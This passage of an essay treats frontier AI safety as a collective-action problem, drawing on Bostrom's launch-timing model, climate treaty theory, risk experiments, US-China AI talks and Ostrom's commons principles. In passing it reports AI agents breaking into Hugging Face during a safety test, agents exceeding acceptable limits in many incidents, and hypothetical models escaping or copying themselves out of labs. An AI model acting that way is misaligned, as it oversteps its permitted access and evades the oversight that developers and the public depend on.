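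Bostrom also considers the possibility that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system and can test it. In one example, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year after that. People facing an initial risk of 20% or 50% should wait 1.3 years before launching. He summarises this strategy as moving quickly towards the capability and pausing before using it.

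A single country or firm may be unable to pause even that briefly without losing its lead. Bostrom says that any lead the front-runner has is a matter of months, so its rivals could catch up before the 1.3 years were up. A self-interested government that wants the pause may therefore need the kind of agreement discussed in the last section. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into military projects or less cooperative countries.

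In response to Bostrom's paper, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, cousin_it, argued that AI could do worse than kill people, because a small group might use it to hold everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failed launch led to 1,400 years of a life as bad as ordinary life is good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%. Another commenter complained that Bostrom gives too little weight to other ways of extending life. If medicine could make people live much longer without superintelligence, they would lose less by waiting. Bostrom agrees, and in the 1.3-year case, a dramatic fall in ordinary death rates would lengthen the best delay to 6.3 years for a risk that started at 50%.

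Jan Kulveit objected that people want things that life expectancy does not measure, such as happy children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for family may make people with grandchildren want to wait and people with dying parents want to hurry. He also said that he was working out one part of a fuller moral view and did not endorse it as the whole. That limits what his paper can show about policy, but the paper does answer what a state should do if it cares only about how long and how well its living citizens live.

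### Counting people who do not exist yet

All these sums leave out future people. Jones tests how much they matter by giving weight to a future population as large as the present one, with each future life worth twice the remaining life of an average American today. The best spending in his main case rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. In his simulations, the average rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of runs in which the best policy is to spend nothing falls from 33% to 15%. His equation also shows what happens if a thousand such populations count:

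| Whose lives count | Best spending per year for ten years | Remaining risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 16% of GDP | 0.67% |
| They and one equally large future population | 30% of GDP | 0.56% |
| They and a thousand such populations | 83% of GDP | 0.50% |

In the last row, people would give up five sixths of their income for a decade. Shulman and Thornley say voters would reject that kind of sacrifice. They expect such a policy to mean higher taxes, cuts to pensions and medical care, and perhaps underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation.

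Jones's numbers only partly support the claim that a policy for the living would reduce the risk by almost as much as one that also counts future generations. In his main case, money can remove at most 0.5 percentage points of risk. Spending for the living removes about two thirds of that, and spending for a thousand future populations removes nearly all of it. Leaving the remaining third in place is a small loss to people now alive but an enormous one if thousands of generations depend on it. But the gap between current spending and spending for the living is much larger than the gap between spending for the living and spending for future populations.

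Concern for future people has a stronger effect on when to launch AI. One LessWrong commenter reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. These people would still expect to live about 1,000 years, but about a quarter of them would die during the wait.

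Whether a state would choose that depends on what its living citizens want for people who don't yet exist. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive had a happy life. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on storing nuclear waste and preventing climate change than on benefits for their current populations, and often leave debts to later ones. Both may be right, since voters may dread the end of humanity and still refuse to pay much to prevent it. Shulman and Thornley suggest that people who care about the far future should try to persuade their fellow citizens. If they succeed, voters would be willing to pay for government projects such as refuges, which would do little for people alive now but could help civilisation recover.

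## What climate agreements show about national self-interest

Governments have spent decades trying to stop each other from free-riding on environmental problems. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with everyone else. *Country-Level Social Cost of Carbon* (Ricke et al., 2018) estimated that each tonne costs the world about $417, of which the United States bears about $48, or 12%. A US government that cared only about this damage to its own citizens would refuse any cut that cost more than $48 a tonne.

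### Agreements that enforce themselves

No world government can make a country sign a treaty or keep one. The economist Scott Barrett therefore asked which agreements countries would join and keep out of self-interest, in the paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and the book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

In his simplest model, each country decides whether to make one unit of cuts, which costs that country c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b. Countries that sign an agreement do whatever is best for them as a group. Suppose b is 1 and c is 2.5. A country acting alone would pay 2.5 to gain 1, so it does nothing. Two countries acting together would each pay 2.5 to gain 2, so they do nothing either. Three is the smallest group for which the cuts are worth making, because each country pays 2.5 to gain 3.

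| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (they make no cuts) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 97.5 | No outsiders | 99 |

If one of three members leaves, the other two stop cutting emissions, and the country that left loses its gain of 0.5. If one of four leaves, the other three keep cutting, and the country that left doubles its gain. Only the agreement with three members is stable. In general, the stable number is the smallest whole number at least as large as c/b, and it does not depend on how many countries exist. The three-member agreement achieves 30% of what full cooperation would in a world of ten countries, and 3% in a world of 100.

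Members of a worldwide agreement among 100 countries could threaten to abandon their emissions cuts if any one of them left. Carrying out the threat would leave each of the other 99 worse off by 96.5, so a country thinking of leaving would expect them not to do it. Barrett therefore counts only threats that countries would have an interest in carrying out.

When c/b is larger, a stable agreement has more members, but countries gain less from cooperating. If b is 1 and c is 90, an agreement among 90 countries is stable, but full cooperation among all 100 would bring each only 10, compared with 97.5 in the first example. If c is less than b, each country makes the cuts on its own and no treaty is needed.

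### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that refrigerators and spray cans once contained. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compares what the two treaties offered the United States. He uses the Environmental Protection Agency's 1988 estimates for Montreal and figures by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto, which are in dollars of different years:

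| Policy | Cost to the United States | Benefit to the United States | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries taking part | $21 billion | About $3.6 trillion | About $170 |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | $21 billion | About $1.4 trillion | Over $60 |
| Kyoto | About $325 billion | About $12 billion | About 4 cents |

Much of the benefit from protecting the ozone layer would go to Americans born later, who don't count under a narrow definition of self-interest. But even if nine tenths of the country's benefit from acting alone went to them, the remaining tenth would have been worth more than six times the cost to the United States.

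American industry also came to support the treaty. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes.

Other countries still had reason to stay out, because CFCs were cheap and a factory could move to wherever they remained legal. The treaty therefore banned members from buying CFCs, or products containing them, from countries that had not joined. In 1990 richer members also agreed to pay poorer members' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every country did. Members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. A United Nations-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

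Kyoto had no comparable penalty for staying out. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was on course to miss its target, and faced no penalty. The 36 countries that took part fully in the first period all complied, though nine did so only by buying credits for reductions elsewhere. Much of the fall in their emissions came from the collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe after communism. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

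Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and submits a new one every five years, but faces no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries kept all their promises, and 2.8°C under existing policies. Both exceed the agreement's goal of well below 2°C, but projections were 3 to 3.5°C when countries adopted it. It is hard to say how much of the improvement the agreement caused, because solar power also became much cheaper in the same period.

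These records fit Barrett's theory fairly well. Montreal covered the whole world and required deep cuts, but the richest countries already wanted those cuts, and the treaty made staying out expensive. Kyoto required costly cuts from a few countries, and Paris calls on every country to contribute but lets each decide how much.

### Penalties for staying out

In Barrett's example, a member of a large agreement gains 1.5 by leaving, because it saves the 2.5 that its cut costs and loses only the 1 that the cut brought it. A penalty above 1.5 on every outsider would therefore keep all the members in, whether there were 10 or 100. Such a penalty is hard to establish at first, because a few countries cannot hurt the rest very much. Suppose the penalty grows in proportion to the number of members, reaching 3 when every other country belongs. A country then gains by joining only if it expects about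 half of the others to join too, which makes this a coordination game. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it.

Nordhaus (2015) proposes something similar in *Climate Clubs*. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, and put the same small tariff on all imports from non-members. A tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, so the threat is more credible than a threat to pollute. In his model of 15 regions, agreements without penalties are stable only if they barely reduce emissions. Tariffs of a few per cent are enough to bring nearly all the regions into a club with a modest carbon price. They work much less well at $100 a tonne, because a country then saves far more by staying out.

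No such club exists yet. The European Union has come closest, with a charge on the carbon content of certain imports that took effect in January 2026. Other governments have objected that the charge is protectionist, and a tariff that one side considers a fair penalty can start a trade war. A club therefore needs members whose economies are large enough to discourage retaliation.

### When nobody knows where the danger lies

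So far, each emissions cut has been assumed to bring the same benefit. If disaster begins at a definite threshold, the last cut needed to avoid it can bring far more benefit than earlier ones. The threat of disaster might then act as the penalty that a treaty lacks. Two research teams tested this idea in experiments with real money.

Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could give €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept what they had left. Otherwise, they lost all of it with a probability that they knew from the start. Ten groups played under each probability:

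| Chance of loss if the group misses its target | A player's expected money if all give €20 | A player's expected money if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Groups facing a 10% risk were better off keeping their money, so it was not irrational for them to fail. With a 90% risk, every player would have had five times as much on average if the group had succeeded, yet half the groups failed. A player may give too little, hoping others will make up the difference, or stop giving because the group seems bound to fail.

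*Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared a known danger point with an uncertain one in an experiment with groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten for 10 cents each and the next ten for €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to every player. When the danger point was known, each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Players could announce a group target and say how many chips they meant to buy, but these promises were not binding.

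If everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who leaves out one €1 chip saves 95 cents and loses €15. Each player therefore does best to buy 15 if the others do, and most groups avoided the disaster. In another version, players knew the danger point but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. This made little difference, because even €10 is far more than the price of a chip.

In a third version, the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Once a group has 100 chips, each further one lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to each player, and every chip also pays each player 5 cents, so a player who spends €1 on a chip gains 20 cents, while the group gains €2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed. Even the 10-cent chips lost money for a selfish player, since all ten players'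 10-cent chips would only bring the total to 100, where disaster was still practically certain.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then varied the uncertainty in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range of possible danger points was narrow, but almost always failed when it was wide. With the payoffs above, a €1 chip repays its buyer only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. If scientists narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50, it would therefore make no difference, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 could allow the group to avoid the disaster.

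Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies these experiments to AI, arguing that developers disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how others would respond to it. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of the danger point are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg found this only for the location. Their result suggests that AI developers need a good idea of which systems would cause a disaster, but need not agree on whether it would cost billions or trillions.

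Suppose ten developers would each lose $40 billion in a disaster, and the industry can prevent it by adopting enough safeguards, which cost $1 billion each. If everyone knows that 30 are needed and 29 are in place, any developer would pay for the last one. If the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, each added safeguard cuts the risk by one percentage point. That is worth $4 billion to the industry but only $400 million to the developer that would have to pay $1 billion for the safeguard, so nobody buys it.

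This argument weakens as the possible loss grows. In the experiment with the widest range, a loss above €95 would have made the €1 chips worth buying once the group had 100 chips. The last section's estimate of the American loss from extinction was $2,310 trillion, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth about $23 trillion. A state that took extinction seriously would keep paying for safety even without knowing where the danger began, unless it thought its rivals' behaviour made its own efforts useless.

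Barrett and Dannenberg's players also chose their contributions only once, so they could not respond to what others contributed. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, can sustain a safe pace because they watch each other and adjust. The players also had only a few euros at stake, so their behavior is a rough guide to how governments would act.

Governments could also set a limit of their own, such as a ban on training any system above a certain size, and punish whoever exceeded it. Violators would face a definite penalty even if the danger was uncertain. But the other members would have to impose that penalty, and their threat to do so must be credible, like any other threat in Barrett's theory.

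### Whether free-riding is the main obstacle

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) dispute the premise that fear of free-riders governs climate policy. If it did, they argue, governments would hold back until others acted and retreat when others did. They find little evidence of this. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the European Union, Japan and Canada ratified it anyway. No country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement when President Trump first announced a withdrawal in 2017.

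Some researchers think the main conflict over climate policy is inside each country, between groups that gain from it and groups that own or work in carbon-heavy industries. Policy changes when one side gains power. Australia, for instance, introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 after a change of government, although little had changed abroad.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* that free-riding theory doesn't predict that countries copy each other. In Barrett's model, a country acting alone gains 1 and pays 2.5 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to change course when another country leaves. Governments that ignore each other may therefore all be doing too little because each would pay more than it gained by acting. Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence counts more strongly against the popular view that each government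 is ready to act and is only waiting for the others than it does against free-riding theory.

Countries may also gain more from their own cuts than Barrett's simplest model allows. Green (2015), in *Nationally Self-Interested Climate Change Mitigation*, argues that most of the reductions the world needs would benefit the countries that made them, through cleaner air, more secure energy supplies and new industries. Parry, Veung and Heine (2014) estimate part of this benefit in *How Much Carbon Pricing Is in Countries' Own Interests?*, a study for the International Monetary Fund. They found that, even without counting climate benefits, the 20 largest emitters would have done best in 2010 with a carbon price averaging $57.50 a tonne, mainly because burning less coal saves lives. Such prices would have cut their emissions by about 13.5%.

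Countries could make a substantial cut in emissions out of self-interest alone, but it would be far from enough to stabilise the climate. If countries failed to make even the cuts that benefit them, fear of free-riders cannot be the whole explanation, because a country keeps the benefit of its cleaner air whatever its neighbours do. Opposition from the industries that would lose is a more likely explanation.

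Some AI safety work has national benefits of this kind. A government that protects its laboratories from foreign thieves keeps its technological lead, and a model that follows instructions is more useful to the country's army and hospitals. When developers delay a system that could escape human control, their country gets a smaller share of the benefit.

Domestic conflict over AI is also visible. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the November 2026 summit in China, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A government held back only by the fear that others would free-ride should welcome rules that bind everyone. Trump's objections suggest that he also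 considers the cost to American companies, or expects the United States to win without such rules.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Far fewer countries can endanger the world with AI than with carbon dioxide. Since most of the leading models come from the United States and China, an agreement between the two would cover most of the danger. In Barrett's model, two countries can sustain an agreement if the cost to each of cutting its emissions is no more than twice the benefit it gets from a single country's cut. Blomquist and colleagues observe that because some countries build frontier AI and others only use it, cooperation on safety depends on a few key decision-makers. They add that great powers could speed up the race by acting without coordination.

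Agreement is harder when the leader stands to gain a lot. A country that pollutes for an extra year gets a year of cheap energy, but it cannot use that to dominate its neighbours. Many people expect a lead in AI to bring more than that. Frudd reports that Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

Suppose two states agree to restrain their AI development. Each state's restraint is worth 1 to each of them and costs that state 1.5, so each gains 0.5 if both comply. If one breaks the agreement openly, the other does too and both get 0, so neither has a reason to break it openly. A state that cheated in secret would get 1 from the other's restraint, so it would comply only if it had more than a 50% chance of being caught in time for the other side to respond. If undetected cheating also brought a lasting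 advantage worth 4, the cheater would gain 5, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed 90%.

AI risk is also much harder to measure than CFC emissions. Scientists can detect CFCs in the air, which makes cheating on the Montreal Protocol risky. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and a year later others traced about half of the increase to eastern China. China acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Training a dangerous AI model leaves no such trace in the air. Inspectors could count advanced chips, but better software lets a developer do more with the same number, and inspectors would learn little from the count about how close a system is to getting out of control.

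Mengesha points out that even harms that have already happened are difficult to classify. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so governments don't have to argue about terms during a crisis. An AI system that copies itself out of a laboratory and then does nothing would fit no such scale. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and governments would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies, so that each could see whether the others planned to respond. These commitments would not solve free-riding, but they could help in a coordination game.

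AI also changes much faster than environmental treaties usually do. Kyoto took more than seven years to come into force, while AI developers replace their leading models several times a year. Montreal's rules partly address this problem, since members can tighten existing limits by a vote that binds all of them, without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure, because any limit written for today's models would soon be out of date.

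The Montreal Protocol's payments to poorer countries would be hard to copy for AI. Giving a country a substitute for CFCs does not endanger the giver. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety work and capabilities work often overlap, so a state that shares its methods for controlling AI may also help a rival build stronger systems.

A club for AI would need something that outsiders want, and advanced chips are the obvious candidate. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. American controls could restrict both sources. But the United States restricts chips to stay ahead and has not offered to relax the limits in return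 for Chinese restraint, so the limits give China no reason to change its behaviour.

### The talks between the United States and China

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The American and Chinese statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in what they call the technology.

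On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

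In Barrett's terms, an agreement between countries to warn each other about AI accidents is easy to keep because it requires very little. Neither country has to slow down or spend much on safety. Suppose an American model escapes during a test and attacks a Chinese power company. A quick warning could stop China from mistaking the accident for an act of war, which serves both countries. The United States might still be tempted to keep quiet because admitting the failure would be embarrassing or would give a rival useful information about the system.

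Exchanging test methods could matter more. If both countries measured dangerous abilities in the same way, they would have a narrower range of possible danger points to disagree about, though Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that this might not help until the range was quite small. Common tests would also let each side check the other's claims, but a country could mislead its rival by showing it a weaker model than its best one.

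Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA. Neither government has defined a major military action or, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

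Both governments have selfish reasons to keep humans in charge, since neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. A commander who expects the other side to let machines decide may feel forced to do the same. Outsiders could not tell whether an officer had studied a machine's recommendation before approving it. The understanding therefore resembles a coordination game in which neither player can see the other's move.

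Neither side has agreed to restrain development itself. Bessent said in the same interview that the United States was ahead in AI and "must stay ahead", Frudd reports. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with a large lead should be more careful than its rival, since it will probably win anyway and has more to lose from a disaster. American officials have instead treated their lead as a reason to go faster, perhaps because they think it is small or because they don't believe a catastrophe is likely.

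The talks have also continued during a dispute over chips. In November the United States further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including through data centres in other countries. China's commerce ministry said that this violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November the ministry extended its suspension of export curbs on minerals that chipmakers need, The Straits Times reports. Each country can evidently still hurt the other's economy enough to keep a trade truce going, which is the kind of leverage that the Montreal Protocol used. Neither government has yet tied that leverage to AI safety.

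The governments scheduled the second round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN, and the presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, thought the two sides might start with something easier, such as farm trade, to build trust. Trust built through farm trade, where customs officers can weigh the goods, would help only if it carried over to AI models, which neither side lets the other inspect.

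## How users of a commons restrain themselves

Groups much smaller than nations also have to stop their members from overusing something they share. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, describes a pasture that anyone may use. Suppose ten herders graze it, and one more cow earns its owner $100 but eats so much grass that the herders together lose $150. The owner bears a tenth of that loss, $15, and so gains $85. Every herder has the same incentive, so they keep adding cows until the pasture is bare.

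Hardin, a biologist, did not expect appeals to conscience to help, because herders who listened would lose out to those who didn't. He thought either somebody must own the pasture or the herders must accept "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and laws. He saw little hope in ownership as a remedy for pollution, since a factory owner whose land reaches the middle of a stream tends to think he has a right to muddy the water.

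The political scientist Elinor Ostrom answered Hardin in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Hardin's pasture has no defined group of users and no rules, which *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calls open access. Many real pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals belong to a known group that has made rules for itself. Ostrom found some groups that had governed themselves for centuries and others that had failed. Like Hardin, she thought that users need rules with penalties, but she denied that an owner or a state always has to supply them. If the same holds for AI, developers could restrain each other without waiting for a law.

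### What AI developers would be using up

Safety knowledge does not fit the comparison with a commons, because it is a public good that developers cannot use up. Garrido-Merchán points out that storing, checking and maintaining shared knowledge uses up labour and money, so parts of it can resemble a commons. His survey covers the data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy that go into AI, but not the danger AI creates.

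A better candidate for the commons is the total risk that society will tolerate. In the forum debate *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, one participant compared protection from extinction to a lighthouse, which serves every ship at once. Another replied that the resource is risky behaviour, because if one actor takes more risk, others can take less before the total becomes unacceptable. Suppose the public would accept a 1% chance of disaster over a decade, so that five developers could each add 0.2 percentage points. If one adds 0.6, the other four have only 0.4 left to share.

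But that shortage exists only if somebody enforces the 1%. Once one boat catches a fish, no other boat can, but a developer that takes a large risk does not physically prevent its rivals from taking one too. Herders can also see the grass getting thinner, whereas risk builds up without visible change until a disaster happens, so developers may not know when they have used up their allowance.

Public trust is the other candidate, and it does visibly decline. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a safety test. In *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk discussion recorded that September, the writer Jasmine Sun described how fear of such agents had merged with existing anger about data centres and AI companies. Because developers share a reputation, a selfish firm has reason both to prevent accidents and to hide them. A firm that succeeds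 in protecting trust may therefore still be creating danger that nobody sees.

### A forest that lasted and a fishery that did not

For centuries, thousands of Japanese villages held mountain forests and meadows in common. Ostrom draws on Margaret McKean's research into three of them near Mount Fuji, where people gathered timber, thatch, animal fodder and plants to fertilise their fields. An assembly of household heads made the rules, and the headman or the assembly announced when cutting could begin. Rights belonged to households, so a large family got no extra share. A family could not split into two households without the village's permission.

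Some villages hired detectives, who patrolled the commons on horseback in pairs. They could demand cash and saké from anyone they caught cutting before the opening day, and keep it. For a worse offence, the village could confiscate the harvest, the tools and the horse, and the offender had to pay to get the tools and horse back. Persistent offenders faced ostracism and, in extreme cases, banishment.

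In one case a detective caught about thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles before the opening day. The headman had set the day later than usual, and they feared losing their vegetable crop without poles to support it. The village let them off with a donation to its school.

A mild first penalty suits people who broke a rule by mistake or out of desperation, because it keeps them in the group. It also shows everyone else that somebody is watching. Ostrom argued that most users will follow a rule if they believe that most others do, so catching a few offenders reassures the rest that others are not taking advantage of them.

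Fishers in Mawelle, a village in Sri Lanka, shared their catch fairly but did not limit the number of nets. They hauled large nets from the beach, and the owners took turns because some places and times were better than others. When the price of fish rose, people made more nets, and the number about tripled between 1940 and the early 1970s. Each net got fewer turns, and the additional ones added cost without adding many fish. The fishers understood what was happening and had a rule against extra nets, but people with political connections persuaded officials not to let the village enforce it.

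Ostrom compared successes and failures like these and listed eight "design principles" that the lasting institutions mostly shared and the failures mostly lacked. She had a limited number of cases, and a group that gets along well may find it easier both to adopt such rules and to survive. However, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good evidence for most of the principles.

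### An experiment with talk and fines

Villages differ in many ways at once, so Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested the main factors behind self-restraint in a laboratory. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words.

In every round, eight students each received tokens to divide between a private account and a common fund. A token in the private account earned 5 cents. A token in the common fund earned 23 − 0.25X cents, where X was the total number of tokens the group put there, so every additional token lowered the return on all the others. The group did best with 36 tokens in the fund, which earned it $3.24 more than the private accounts would have. But at that point, a player who added one more token gained about 7.6 cents and cost the other seven 7.9 cents together. Selfish players would therefore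 keep adding tokens until the fund held 64, when the group's gain would be 39% of the maximum.

In some versions the players could talk, and in some they could pay a fee to fine another player by two or four times as much. The table shows the share of the possible gain that groups reached in the versions with 25 tokens each:

| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
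|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine each other without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with a system of fines imposed on them | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once and vote against having fines | 56% | 56% |
| Talk once and vote to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Talk more than doubled the gain, though it should have made no difference to selfish players, since nothing bound them to their promises. Fines without talk were nearly useless, because players spent heavily on them and some fined others in revenge. Groups that agreed on a plan and chose their own penalties did best. They broke the agreement in about 4% of decisions, compared with 42% in groups that voted against fines. The fines cost little because the players seldom had to use them.

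The groups that voted for fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, and the stakes were only a few dollars. Players who could fine each other saw exactly how many tokens each person had put in the fund. AI developers have no such record of the risks the others take.

### Ostrom's principles applied to frontier AI

Small groups govern themselves more easily, but Ostrom also found self-governing irrigation systems with thousands of members, so small size is not one of her eight principles. Frontier AI has the advantage of small numbers, with only a few leading developers in two countries, but the principles are harder for it to meet.

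The first is clear boundaries around the resource and the people entitled to use it. Japanese villages, for example, kept a list of entitled households. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, calls "frontier model" a moving label. European Union law sets its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, while California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would count in Europe but not in California. Both thresholds are clear on paper, but as methods improve, developers can build more dangerous models below them.

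Rules should also fit local conditions, and members should contribute in proportion to what they take. A flat fee would burden small developers most, though they may add the least risk. Requiring every developer to devote the same share of its computing power to safety would fit better, but it would still favour a firm with a large enough lead to absorb the delay.

Ostrom's third principle is that most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. AI developers could easily give one another a say in their rules. But villagers who overcut their forest went without wood themselves the next year, so a rule that was good for the village assembly was good for nearly everyone affected. AI developers would bear only a small part of a disaster, and the rest of the world has no say in the rules they make among themselves.

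Monitoring, the fourth, is weak because rivals cannot see the models a developer uses only internally. Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make any agreed pace hard to check. Breaches are also hard to count, because inspectors would have to decide which were trivial. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly news survey, relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Dario Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to developers, and Elon Musk has proposed that rival laboratories test one another's models before release. Musk's proposal is closer to how Ostrom's villages worked, where users watched each other, but a rival may also want to copy what it inspects or exaggerate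 its faults.

The fifth is graduated penalties. These would suit a late incident report or a skipped test. A developer might get a private warning first, then a public one, then a fine. They don't suit a release that ends in catastrophe, because there would be no later offence to punish more heavily. Penalties therefore have to apply to the steps that make a disaster more likely, and developers disagree about which steps those are.

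Frontier AI developers lack a quick and cheap way to settle disputes, which is the sixth principle. If one developer accused another of breaking a safety promise today, it could only quarrel in public or sue, and the lawsuit could last longer than the model stayed on sale.

The seventh is that the state at least leaves users alone to organise, which is where Mawelle failed. The American government has encouraged developers to agree on standards, but competition law may treat an agreement to slow down as a cartel that restricts output. Fladgate reports that Amodei asked for a narrow exemption and that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Ferguson warned that developers could be trying to entrench themselves against competitors. This worry is reasonable, since a rule that delayed every new model by a year would protect the firms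 already selling one.

The last principle, for large systems, is that small groups sit within bigger ones, as local canal associations do within a river valley. AI has some of these layers, including safety teams inside firms, industry bodies, national testing institutes and the new talks between the United States and China. So far, none of them can refer a case to a more powerful body.

Shared norms help sustain these restraints, but the evidence for such norms among AI developers is mixed. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, according to Fladgate, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that laboratories already have strong reasons of their own to move safely. A participant in the forum debate noted that a group can't agree to punish people for making things worse if its members disagree about whether the danger is real. Another added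 that the disagreement partly reflects people's interests, just as smokers and tobacco workers were the least likely to believe that smoking was dangerous.

### Conditions for cooperation between firms

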